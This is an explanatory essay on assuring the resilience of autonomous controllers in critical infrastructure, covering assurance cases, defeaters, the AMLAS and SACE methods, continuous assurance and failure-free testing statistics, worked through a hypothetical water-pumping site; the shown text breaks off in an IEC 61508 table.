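# Assured resilience of autonomous systems in critical infrastructure

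## What do autonomy, resilience and assurance mean for an essential service?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm public health, safety, security or the economy. It includes power grids, waterworks, railways and telephone networks by any definition, but governments differ on what else counts. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities names eleven sectors, including banking and public administration as well as energy, transport and drinking water, according to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026). Software now does much of the routine control work in these sectors, in some places without anyone approving its individual decisions. Assured resilience is the attempt to justify confidence that the service will keep running, or recover soon enough, when something goes wrong.

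### The control loop and degrees of autonomy

This software is part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as examples. Because OT can control equipment directly, an error such as a wrong pump speed can empty a tank, whereas a wrong figure in an office spreadsheet can often wait until morning to be corrected.

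The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures part of a physical process, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with the level the operator wants and works out a command. An actuator, here the motor drive of a pump, carries out the command. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. Because the parts form a loop, a fault in one soon affects the others. For example, if the level sensor sticks at "full", a controller that is working correctly will stop the pump.

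Here, an autonomous system is one that chooses and carries out control actions without a person approving each one. A float switch that starts a pump at one level and stops it at another also acts without approval, but few people would call it autonomous, because an engineer fixed all of its behaviour in advance. Definitions differ once software has some latitude. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three expert workshops, describe autonomy as a capability that lets systems operate without direct human control. Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems*, define it more narrowly, as deciding and acting without human supervision or control. A treatment plant that runs itself while an operator watches a screen is autonomous by the first definition but not the second. The first suits infrastructure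 better, because a supervisor contributes nothing in the minutes before noticing a fault.

Sharma and Pursiainen divide the human role into four modes. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. They recommend this mode for restoring service after a failure. With a human on the loop, also called supervised autonomy, the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and may override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody routinely takes part. They reserve this mode for tasks where people are physically too slow, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, and only within preset safety limits and with a fallback. A human in command sets the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation. One plant may run several of these modes at once or switch between them. The line between supervised and unsupervised operation is also less clear in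 practice, since an operator nominally supervising dozens of sites is out of the loop at each one for most of any given hour.

A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation, is harder to vouch for than a float switch, mainly because of what it may do in conditions its training did not cover. In those conditions, Sharma and Pursiainen write, it may fail to act, revert to brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with Australian partners, also warns that process models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed.

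### Safety, reliability, security and resilience

People often confuse four properties of a service: safety, reliability, security and resilience. Safety is the avoidance of harm to people, property or the environment. Reliability concerns whether the system keeps doing its job; *The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Withstanding Threats* (2019) defines it as the ability to perform within acceptable thresholds. Security concerns deliberate interference, which is why writers tend to say "hazard" for a fire or a flood and "threat" when somebody intends the damage (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, 2023). Resilience concerns how the service performs during and after a disturbance.

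These properties can conflict. A pump controller that shuts down at every doubtful reading may be safe in that it never bursts a main, but it may also cut off a town's water once a week. Strigini (2012) makes the general point in *Fault tolerance and resilience* that, under the constraints of a particular system, increasing safety may reduce availability, the fraction of time for which the system delivers its service, and vice versa. The conflict is serious for an essential service because a shutdown that protects the equipment also harms the people who depend on it.

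Resilience is the least settled of the four terms. Mentges and colleagues cite a review that compared 251 definitions of it. Some authors use it to mean an ability of the system, others the process of recovery, and others a measure such as the speed of return. The disagreement matters in practice because an operator who buys a "resilient" controller and the supplier who sells it may have different tests in mind.

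### Laprie's definition

In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Jean-Claude Laprie defines resilience as the "persistence of dependability when facing changes". Laprie, a French computer scientist, worked on the vocabulary of dependable computing from the early 1980s. A presentation at the DEOS International Symposium (2010) traces the wording of his definition to a paper he gave at a conference on dependable systems in June 2008.

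The definition relies on the older term "dependability", which Laprie defines as delivering service that one can justifiably trust, and hence avoiding failures that are unacceptably frequent or severe. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell had already used the term in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* to cover reliability, availability, safety, security and related attributes. A dependable system may therefore fail, but somebody has to decide how frequent and how severe its failures can acceptably be.

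Laprie classifies changes by nature (functional, environmental or technological), by prospect (foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen) and by timing (from seconds to years). For a water company, a planned software update is a foreseen technological change. A new housing estate that shifts the daily pattern of demand is a foreseeable functional change that unfolds over months. The scheme also includes attacks and physical faults, so the definition covers a broken sensor too.

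Laprie's approach is useful because it ties resilience to things that people already measure. He put the availability of classical infrastructures such as energy and water supply at 99.999 per cent or better, which allows about five minutes of outage a year, and that of well-managed computer systems at 99.99 per cent, which allows about 53 minutes. That gap is a reason for caution about letting computer systems run infrastructure. But annual availability alone is a poor measure of resilience, because a site that loses five minutes a year to routine switching can meet the 99.999 per cent level, and so can a site that has had no outages only because no flood has yet reached it.

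Strigini illustrates a related difficulty with two imaginary computers in an electrically noisy room. One has heavy shielding that keeps the noise out. The other has no shield and often fails briefly, but it recovers every time, so both deliver equally good service. Many people would call only the second resilient, yet its customers are no better off. If there is a reason to prefer it, it is that its recovery mechanisms may also help against problems that a shield would not stop. That depends on what those problems are and how likely they are. The service delivered under stated disturbances is therefore what matters, and "bouncing back" is one way to protect it.

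### Woods's four senses

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and organisations cope with surprise, took a different route in a 2015 article and separated four concepts that share the one label. Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, illustrates each from the power grid:

- Robustness: the system continues to function as intended. Composite poles let a line survive a storm.
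- Rebound: the system returns to its earlier function. Repair crews replace what the storm broke.
- Extensibility: the system stretches to meet needs outside its normal range. Eisenberg's example is a backup generator in a blackout.
- Adaptability: the system changes so as to support new functions, as when a utility installs microgrids, small networks that can run on their own.

The generator is a doubtful example of extensibility, since whoever installed it had foreseen the blackout. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) applies the term to less predictable events. Every system has an envelope of performance, because its resources are finite and its surroundings vary. Brittleness is the rapid collapse of performance when events push the system past the edge of that envelope, and "graceful extensibility" is the ability to stretch beyond the edge by bringing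 in new resources, responses and priorities. Woods's model case is an emergency department that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty accident. He adds that operators tend to misjudge where the edge is, and that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. He bases this on case studies of hospitals, accidents and military history, so it is better treated as a warning than as a measure of how often such misjudgements occur.

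An engineer can state robustness and rebound as claims of the form "if this happens, the service will not fall below that level, or will return to it by then", which a test or an incident can show to be false. Extensibility is hard to state this way because it concerns surprises, which by definition nobody prepared for. Strigini explains where the difficulty begins. For a familiar hardware failure, an analyst can often trust the predicted frequency and work out how much a spare component helps. For rare software failures, the frequency is very uncertain, but an analyst can still decide which designs would tolerate them. For events that violate the model's assumptions, designers can keep an open mind but have no indication of how well they have done. His examples include high-availability systems that went down because maintenance staff left them running on backup batteries until the batteries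 ran out.

A claim can still indirectly include some of what Woods means by resilience. He proposes monitoring saturation, the degree to which current events have used up a system's room for manoeuvre. An operator can state and check how much room remains, for example by counting the litres in a tank or the trained staff on call. Adaptability can likewise support a commitment to review and revise, but it can hardly support a prediction that the revisions will succeed.

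A resilience claim can cover some unforeseen events if it lists disturbances by their effects rather than their causes. This matters because Mentges and colleagues define resilience as the ability to deal with the impacts of "unspecific and possibly unforeseen" events, so a list of causes may describe only ordinary fault tolerance. A claim about twenty minutes without pumping holds whether the cause was a software bug, a lightning strike or something no analyst had thought of, as long as the rest of the equipment still works. Whoever makes the claim should say that it does not cover an event that disables the pumps and their backup together, or that lasts longer than anyone allowed for.

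### What an assurable claim must contain

Assurance is justified confidence, open to outside examination, that a system has a stated property. An experienced operator's private conviction does not qualify, even if it is well founded, and neither do many marketing claims, because they do not state a specific property. Topcu and colleagues insist that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that its makers should state what it does and does not guarantee. Engineers usually present the argument as an assurance case, which links a claim to its evidence and assumptions.

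"The system is resilient" cannot serve as the top claim in that structure, because no observation would count against it. Suppose a storm cuts a town's water supply to 40 per cent of demand for six hours, and the supply then recovers. One engineer could call the system resilient because it recovered, while another could disagree because of the six-hour shortage. Five additions to the claim would settle the disagreement.

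1. The service. Mentges and colleagues note that resilience makes sense only where someone can define an acceptable state, since otherwise there is nothing to maintain or restore. They also distinguish measures of availability (the number of working pipes), productivity (the share of water demand met) and quality (an index of water quality), and the same afternoon can look good on one and bad on another.
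2. The disturbances. No single scale of stress exists. As Strigini points out, a system that achieved 99 per cent availability in one test environment need not achieve it in another that seems milder, and the better of two systems in the test may be the worse in the field.
3. The minimum service level, which fixes how far performance may sink on the way.
4. The recovery time, without which a town that gets its water back next month has recovered.
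5. The operating envelope, meaning the conditions under which the claim holds. They include demand, weather, staffing and the state of the equipment when trouble starts.

Duration also matters. Campean and colleagues found no approach to resilience assurance comparable with what exists for the safety of autonomous systems, and they base their own proposal on mission and duration. In their example, a family uses a driverless car for the school run, and the parents need to know both that today's journey will be safe and that the arrangement will last the school year. The claim that a backup can support likewise depends on whether it works for an hour or a week.

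### A pumping site and its claim

A hypothetical water company illustrates the five items. It runs 50 identical pumping sites. At each site, a learned controller sets the pump speeds every minute. That is 1,440 decisions a day per site and 72,000 across the company, far too many for staff to approve individually. The pumps feed a tank that holds 6,000 cubic metres, including 1,000 reserved for fighting fires. Customers draw 1,000 cubic metres an hour on average and 1,600 an hour during a daily three-hour peak. If the learned controller fails, a fixed-rule backup controller can take over. The backup needs 15 minutes to start, and the cautious assumption is that no water enters the tank during that time. It then delivers a steady 1,200 cubic metres an hour.

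The tank is the oldest form of resilience on the site. When full it holds 5,000 cubic metres above the fire reserve, enough for five hours at average demand with no pumping at all, or for a little over three hours at the peak rate. The backup falls 400 cubic metres an hour short during the peak and depends on the tank to cover the difference. A complete claim for one site might read:

> If the learned controller stops or sets pump speeds that are too low, for whatever reason, the site will still meet all customer demand and keep the fire reserve of 1,000 cubic metres intact. The backup will deliver 1,200 cubic metres an hour within 20 minutes of the fault (5 to detect it and 15 to start). The tank will be back to 3,000 cubic metres within 12 hours, and the site can run on the backup for seven days. This holds if the tank contains at least 3,000 cubic metres when the fault begins; demand stays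 at or below 1,000 cubic metres an hour, except during one three-hour peak a day of at most 1,600 cubic metres an hour; and the backup, pumps, mains, level sensor, power supply and water source are working.

The worst moment for the fault is the start of the peak. For 20 minutes nothing enters the tank and customers draw 533 cubic metres. Over the remaining 2 hours 40 minutes, the backup supplies 1,067 less than customers use. The tank therefore drops by 1,600, from 3,000 to 1,400, which is 400 above the fire reserve. Once demand returns to 1,000 an hour, the backup adds 200 an hour to the tank, which is back at 3,000 after eight hours, or eleven hours after the fault. In Woods's terms, the supply to customers is robust, since they notice nothing, and the tank level rebounds.

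The margin of 400 cubic metres means the site could tolerate detection of the fault after 25 minutes instead of 5. Each extra minute before detection at the start of the peak uses 20 cubic metres of that margin, the difference between no pumping and backup pumping. The starting level matters more. If the tank had held only 2,500 cubic metres, the same fault, detected on time, would have used 100 cubic metres of the fire reserve. The learned controller determines how full the tank is on an ordinary day and may let it run low to save on electricity, so a claim that assumes a fuller tank could be true but seldom apply. Something other than the learned controller has to keep the level above 3,000 cubic metres.

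The wording also covers only pump speeds that are too low, so a command that overfilled the tank or burst a main would need a separate safety claim. It allows no exceptions, but real backups sometimes fail to start. A candid company would add the probability of correct service given that the disturbance has occurred, which Strigini calls a coverage factor. The wording also applies to only one site. If a faulty software update reached all 50 sites at the peak, their backups would deliver 60,000 cubic metres an hour against a demand of 80,000, and the water level in every tank would fall at the same time.

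## How is an assurance case built, and kept valid as the system changes?

The claim for the pumping site is precise but still needs support, which an assurance case provides. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to review such cases, describes three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of concrete facts about the system, such as test results, specifications and simulation records. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers break the main claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by a particular document.

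A case also contains assumptions, which the argument relies on but does not prove. For example, the pumping claim holds only if the water source is working. Because the claim states this condition, a reader can ask the hydrologists about it. Yu and colleagues report that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

For an autonomous system, neither compliance with a standard nor years of trouble-free operation is likely to be enough. In *Autonomy*, the safety consultancy Adelard points to the lack of validated standards for such new technology, and doubts that trials and experience can justify deployment by themselves, especially when security threats are considered. An assurance argument can combine compliance, experience and analysis of the product, and it shows how much weight each one carries.

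### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, such as a burst main that could push demand at the pumping site far above 1,600 cubic metres an hour. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a flow meter that nobody has calibrated for five years. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the fault monitor and the backup controller may each pass their own tests and still fail together, because both depend on one network switch. Undercutting defeaters are probably the easiest to overlook, since every document in the file may be correct.

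Engineers answer a defeater with further argument and evidence, or they change the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that the structure of the case grows as they do so. Some engineers use eliminative argumentation, in which they build the whole case out of doubts and try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe instead of confirming that it is safe.

### Two notations

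Long arguments are hard to follow in prose because cross-references pile up, so most engineers draw the case as a diagram. Yu and colleagues call Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) the most used graphical notation. GSN shows each claim as a rectangle (a "goal"), each step of argument as a parallelogram (a "strategy") and each item of evidence as a circle (a "solution"). Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context, such as the operating envelope. A hollow diamond under a box marks a claim not yet developed. An extension to the notation lets reviewers draw defeaters on the same diagram.

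Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the same content under plainer names. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tightened it into a method called Assurance 2.0. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the method allows only five kinds of argument step. The pumping site's case uses all five. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "the site is resilient" became a claim with specific volumes and times. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Calculation derives a result, such as the lowest level the tank will reach. Evidence incorporation attaches a document to a claim. Substitution replaces one claim with another, and Bloomfield and Rushby use it to separate a measurement ("the flow meter showed 1,200 in every trial") from the conclusion the company wants to draw ("the backup delivers 1,200 cubic metres an hour").

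They also expect each step to be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true. Steps in free-form diagrams often don't meet this standard. The usual remedy is to add a side-claim, for example that the parts listed under a claim cover all of it.

### A case for the pumping site

The top claim is the one already given for the site, and five narrower claims support it. The evidence, like the site, is hypothetical.

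| Claim | Evidence | A defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tank holds at least 3,000 cubic metres whenever the learned controller is in charge. | Test record of a separate level relay that hands the site to the backup at 3,000; twelve months of tank-level logs | The relay and the logs depend on the same level sensor. |
| A monitor detects the fault within 5 minutes. | Report on tests in which engineers froze, cut off and lowered the controller's commands | No test included a slow decline in pump speed. |
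| The backup delivers 1,200 cubic metres an hour within 15 minutes of the signal. | Log of monthly start-up trials; flow-meter calibration certificate | Technicians prepared the backup before each trial. |
| The stored water covers the shortfall, and the tank is back to 3,000 within 12 hours. | Water-balance calculation; tank survey; three years of hourly demand records | A new housing estate may raise demand. |
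| The site can run on the backup for seven days. | Report on a seven-day trial; maintenance records | The trial took place in a cool month with low demand. |

The fourth claim depends on the earlier calculation that the tank falls from 3,000 to 1,400 cubic metres. The fifth depends on the daily balance between water pumped and water used. At the limits of the operating envelope, customers use 25,800 cubic metres a day and the backup can pump 28,800, so the tank gains more between peaks than it loses during them.

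Working through one defeater shows how a case develops. Suppose the learned controller slows the pumps so gradually that the monitor misses it. The level relay still acts when the tank falls to 3,000 cubic metres. Even at the start of the peak, the site then loses only the 15 minutes of start-up, and the tank falls no lower than 1,500. This answers the defeater but makes the case depend even more on the level sensor, which the relay and the logs already rely on. If the sensor reads more than 400 cubic metres too high, the fire reserve is no longer secure against a fault at the start of the peak. A sensible response is for the company to fit a second sensor of a different make and add a claim that the two agree closely enough.

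None of the five claims is about whether the learned controller chooses good pump speeds. This omission is deliberate, because of how autonomy affects ordinary assurance methods.

### The premises that autonomy weakens

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers assure a conventional critical system such as an autopilot. The engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards and set safety requirements. They then check that those requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify that the product meets the specification, and assemble the assurance case. In doing so, they assume that the specification is complete enough to verify against, that they know the environment well enough to search for hazards, that the design will not change, and usually that a trained person can step in.

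Several methods try to make up for the loss of these premises. The University of York developed AMLAS for machine-learning components and SACE for whole autonomous systems. UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products, and Yu and colleagues list it among the standards that endorse assurance cases. Assurance 2.0 applies to critical systems generally. Nobody claims that these methods fully make up for the loss. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, say only that their extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

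The most obvious difficulty is that a learned controller has no complete specification. An engineer can check a fixed-rule pump controller against a document that states what it should do, but no document states the right pump speed for every combination of tank level, hour, weather and electricity price. With such a document, the company would have little need for a learned controller. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) propose a narrower specification. Engineers allocate some of the whole system's safety requirements to the learned component and translate those into properties they can test. In the guidance's driving example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a limit on the box the model draws around a person, which may be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the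 smallest box that would contain them. A water company might similarly require the model to command more inflow than the forecast demand whenever the tank is below 3,500 cubic metres within two hours of the peak.

AMLAS then follows the component through data management, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 items of safety evidence in the process and works through a full case for the learned part of an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. So the method is usable, at least for that kind of component. But AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised learning done before deployment, mostly for classification. A pump controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator is outside that focus, although the guidance suggests that its advice on requirements and data may still help.

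Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying less on the component. They write that where engineers cannot understand in detail how it works, black-box methods such as random testing give very low confidence, and another part of the system must compensate. In line with this advice, the pumping case relies on the tank, the relay and the backup. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues similarly allow that redundancy from parts that do not learn can reduce what has to be proved about the learned part.

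A simple backup makes verification easier, but it does not address a hazard missing from the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation. They trace the accidents to inadequate safety requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not cover a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. At the pumping site, the requirements omitted the dependence on one level sensor, and even perfect verification of the relay would not have revealed it.

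Much of the method in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, that nobody can list every scenario in an environment such as a city street. Engineers following the method instead define an operating envelope, identify scenarios within it as completely as they can, and keep the unidentified remainder small. The assurance case then needs one branch for operation inside the envelope and another for operation outside it. By that standard the pumping case is incomplete, because it does not cover what happens when demand exceeds 1,600 cubic metres an hour.

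The system must also detect the boundary, and may have no direct way to do so. SACE gives the example of a car that may drive itself only below a certain intensity of rain, and judges this by whether its automatic wipers have gone to their rapid setting. Sensors lag and drift, so engineers build in a margin. A drone cleared for winds below 15 kilometres an hour might treat 12 as its limit. Engineers also need to stop the system from switching rapidly in and out of autonomous operation near the boundary. A waterworks has fewer variables than a street, but the same problems arise. The site measures the flow leaving the tank, which can understate demand because a low-pressure main delivers less than customers would use.

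The York guidance allows a human fallback but expects the analysis to cover its weaknesses. Under AMLAS, engineers must account for automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, when they decide how well the learned component has to perform. SACE lists slow handover, poor monitoring and fading skills among the difficulties. It also recommends UL 4600 as a companion, which likewise applies to the whole product. The pumping case avoids relying on a human fallback for the first seven days by giving no credit to human intervention, except for the maintenance that keeps the backup running.

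### Keeping the case valid

The University of York's *Assurance* page warns that a system that adjusts itself by learning could be demonstrably safe one day and unsafe the next. An ordinary software update has a similar effect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, cautions that evidence for one configuration may no longer hold after a material change. SACE is of limited help because it covers only the work done before deployment.

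The response is continuous assurance, in which engineers maintain the case for as long as the system runs. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite a survey that found present maintenance largely manual, costly and prone to error, with estimates of what each change affects that tend to be too pessimistic. They propose a cycle with roughly these steps:

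1. Before deployment, engineers label each claim with the assumptions it depends on, the monitor that will test them and the estimated cost of redoing the evidence.
2. During operation, the monitors compare those assumptions with events. If an assumption fails, or a numerical confidence score drops below a threshold (0.95 in one example), the claim reopens.
3. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers collect the changed models, the logs, the incident reports and the reopened claims. They trace the links from each change and sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
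4. They rank the invalid and uncertain claims by cost and importance for safety, and choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review for each.
5. When the new evidence is ready, they close the claim, record a new version and reset the monitor.

The third step saves the most work, as the pumping site shows. Suppose the supplier delivers a retrained model. The records of backup trials, the tank survey and the demand history are unaffected. Engineers must reopen the detection claim and repeat its tests, because the new model may fail in ways that the earlier tests did not imitate. The year of tank-level logs also becomes much less useful, because it shows how low the old model let the tank run. AMLAS suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while a stable one stays in use. The company could let the new model calculate pump speeds for a few weeks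 without sending them to the pumps. This would reveal strange commands but not their cumulative effect, because the tank level that the new model receives each minute results from the old model's decisions. The company would then have to run a trial at one site with the tank kept full.

A new level sensor affects different claims. It requires calibration, a new trip test of the relay and a check of the learned controller, which was trained on data with the old sensor's noise and delay. The error limit of 400 cubic metres stays the same because it comes from the water balance.

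Drift is harder to notice because nobody has changed anything. Suppose the housing estate raises the peak to *P* cubic metres an hour. By the same water balance as before (20 minutes without pumping, then the backup), the tank falls by

*P*/3 + (8/3)(*P* − 1,200) = 3*P* − 3,200.

At a peak demand of 1,600 cubic metres an hour, this gives the same drop of 1,600 cubic metres as before. The fire reserve survives a drop of up to 2,000, so it is secure until the peak reaches about 1,733 an hour. The recovery promise fails above a peak of about 1,667, because the tank can regain at most 1,800 cubic metres in the nine hours left after a three-hour peak. Demand outside the peak leaves even less margin. To regain 1,600 cubic metres in nine hours, the backup needs a surplus of 178 an hour, which it has only while ordinary demand stays below about 1,022. The claim's limit for those hours is 1,000, so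 the margin is little more than 2 per cent.

The company should therefore watch demand between the peaks most closely. It should also track the size and length of the peak, the lowest tank level each day, the difference between the two level sensors, the start-up time in each backup trial and the number of times the relay acts. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues recommend a statistical check that the inputs stay close to the training data. This check could reveal an unfamiliar pattern of demand before the tank level does, although unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to bad decisions.

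The company also needs a rule for what the controller may do while a claim is open. For some claims, the company should withdraw the controller's authority and run the site on the backup, for example when the model version differs from the one in the case or a fault monitor has failed its test. If the company can choose the moment, it should act just after the peak. The 15-minute start-up then uses 250 cubic metres, which the backup replaces in an hour and a quarter. After withdrawal, the case supports only seven days on the backup.

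In other situations, withdrawing the learned controller would make matters worse. If demand has outgrown the envelope, the backup's fixed output contributes to the problem, and keeping more water in the tank is a better response. If the backup has failed its monthly trial, the company should leave the learned controller in charge, fill the tank, post staff at the site and repair the backup. Each claim therefore needs its own rule, which engineers should write before the claim reopens.

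### What the 2025 framework demonstrated

Abeywickrama and colleagues tested only the design-time part of their cycle. Their example was a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A simple supervisory program, called a "safety wrapper", sits between the navigation software and the motors. It slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a second, higher one. In both cases, the wrapper ignores commands from the operator.

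The team modelled the robot in two ways. They used RoboChart, a language for describing robot software, and a checking tool called FDR4 to check every possible behaviour of the model. The check confirmed, for example, that the wrapper cannot get stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. The untimed version of that check covered 209 states and 415 transitions. They also used PRISM, a tool for models that involve chance, to calculate quantities such as the probability that a mission succeeds or that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

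The study introduced a software plug-in that links PRISM to the assurance case. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the plug-in reruns the analysis and redraws the corresponding GSN argument with the new results, which removes a source of copying errors. Engineers still had to link the RoboChart results by hand and insert the labels that later monitoring would need. The study leaves runtime monitoring, learned components and the handling of updates to future work, so it has not yet shown that a case can be kept valid as a learned controller changes. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a related method that centres engineering on an evolving assurance case, with an autonomous underwater vehicle as its example.

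Automatic regeneration of an assurance case cannot detect a mismatch between a formula and its description, as one of the published properties shows. The description says that warning-level radiation *always* triggers the cautious mode, but the formula requires only that, with probability one, the robot at some point encounters warning-level radiation while in that mode. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second could satisfy it. This leaves a gap in the step from measured claim to useful claim, which a plug-in would reproduce in every new version of the case, so a person has to check the formula against its description.

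### Confirmation bias

People who build an assurance case usually want the system to go into service. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that those who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review of 2009 concluded that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe anyway. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases, along with their dependence on the regulatory culture around them.

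Defenders of assurance cases concede much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning, in which developers seek the strongest argument they can make. It proposes adding a systematic search for defeaters. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also proposes countercases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished case to refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The conclusion meets their standard when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. This standard is demanding, but it depends on the imagination of the people applying it, and the Nimrod team would presumably have thought they met it.

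Engineers ask how much a result adds to their prior belief in a claim, and whether it would support a rival claim equally well. For example, the pumping site's backup started in all twelve monthly trials. If the backup starts on 99 per cent of occasions, twelve successes have a probability of 0.89. If it starts on only 90 per cent, the probability is 0.28, so the trials favour the 99 per cent figure by about three to one. A rival claim is that the backup always starts when technicians have prepared it, and seldom otherwise. If that is true and technicians prepared it before each trial, twelve successes were certain. The trials therefore do nothing to rule out the rival claim, and the company needs at least some unannounced starts.

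Independent review is another safeguard, but a weak one if reviewers lack time and expertise. Yu and colleagues write that the developer usually reviews its own case first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Independent reviewers typically know far less about the system than its builders do. They may have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, and some end up commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

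There is little evidence that any of this reduces bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias when it isn't systematic. Some organisations search once, while others return repeatedly to the riskiest areas. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar and Hunter, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater and reports that it exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies. That is encouraging, but the people who applied the method had also designed it. Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers of cases from healthcare, vehicles and computing. They conclude that human reviewers are still necessary, because the models found some real problems but also invented others and made comments too general to use. The study scored the reviews on how coherent, useful and informative they were.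 A more direct test of whether writing defeaters helps would plant known errors in a set of cases, ask only half of the reviewers to write defeaters, and count how many errors each group found.

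## How much can testing and formal proof establish?

The evidence in an assurance case comes either from watching a system run or from reasoning about its design. Testing exercises the real controller, but only in the situations that arise during the tests. Formal proof shows mathematically that a property holds in every case, including untested ones, but it applies to a model that may differ from the real system. How much testing can establish depends mainly on how rare failures are supposed to be.

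### The failure-free testing rule

A dangerous failure is one that can lead to the harm the assurance case is meant to rule out. Suppose a controller has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without one is e^(−*rt*). Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than *r* need a test so long that a controller with exactly that rate would pass it only 5 per cent of the time:

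e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3/*r*.

For 99 per cent confidence, the test takes about 4.6/*r*.

To support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the pumping company therefore needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years at one site. If its 50 sites are alike and fail independently, they reach that total in 6,000 hours each, about eight months. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 6,800 years with all 50 sites running. The first rate is still a modest target, because 50 sites that only just met it would together have a failure about every twelve weeks.

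The 95 per cent figure means that a controller with a failure rate of *r* or worse would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the test. It is not the probability that this controller's failure rate is below *r*, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

The same reasoning applies to equipment that operates only when needed, with starts in place of hours. The backup's twelve successful monthly trials rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure probabilities above 22 per cent per start. To show at the same confidence that the probability is no more than 1 per cent, the company needs 299 starts in a row without a failure. Monthly trials would take 25 years to provide these at one site but only six months across all 50, which is feasible. The results would count only if technicians did not prepare the backups before the trials.

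If the software fails once during the test and nobody changes it, the company can still support a claim of the same failure rate by extending the test to about 4.7/*r* hours. If engineers correct the fault, they have a new version and must start counting test hours again from zero.

### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, sorts those functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the most demanding. One of its annexes applies the testing rule to software that already has a history of use, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the figures. The table below gives the figures for 95 per cent confidence and adds the time needed to reach them across the 50 pumping sites.

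| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Time across 50 sites | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 7 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 68 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 |
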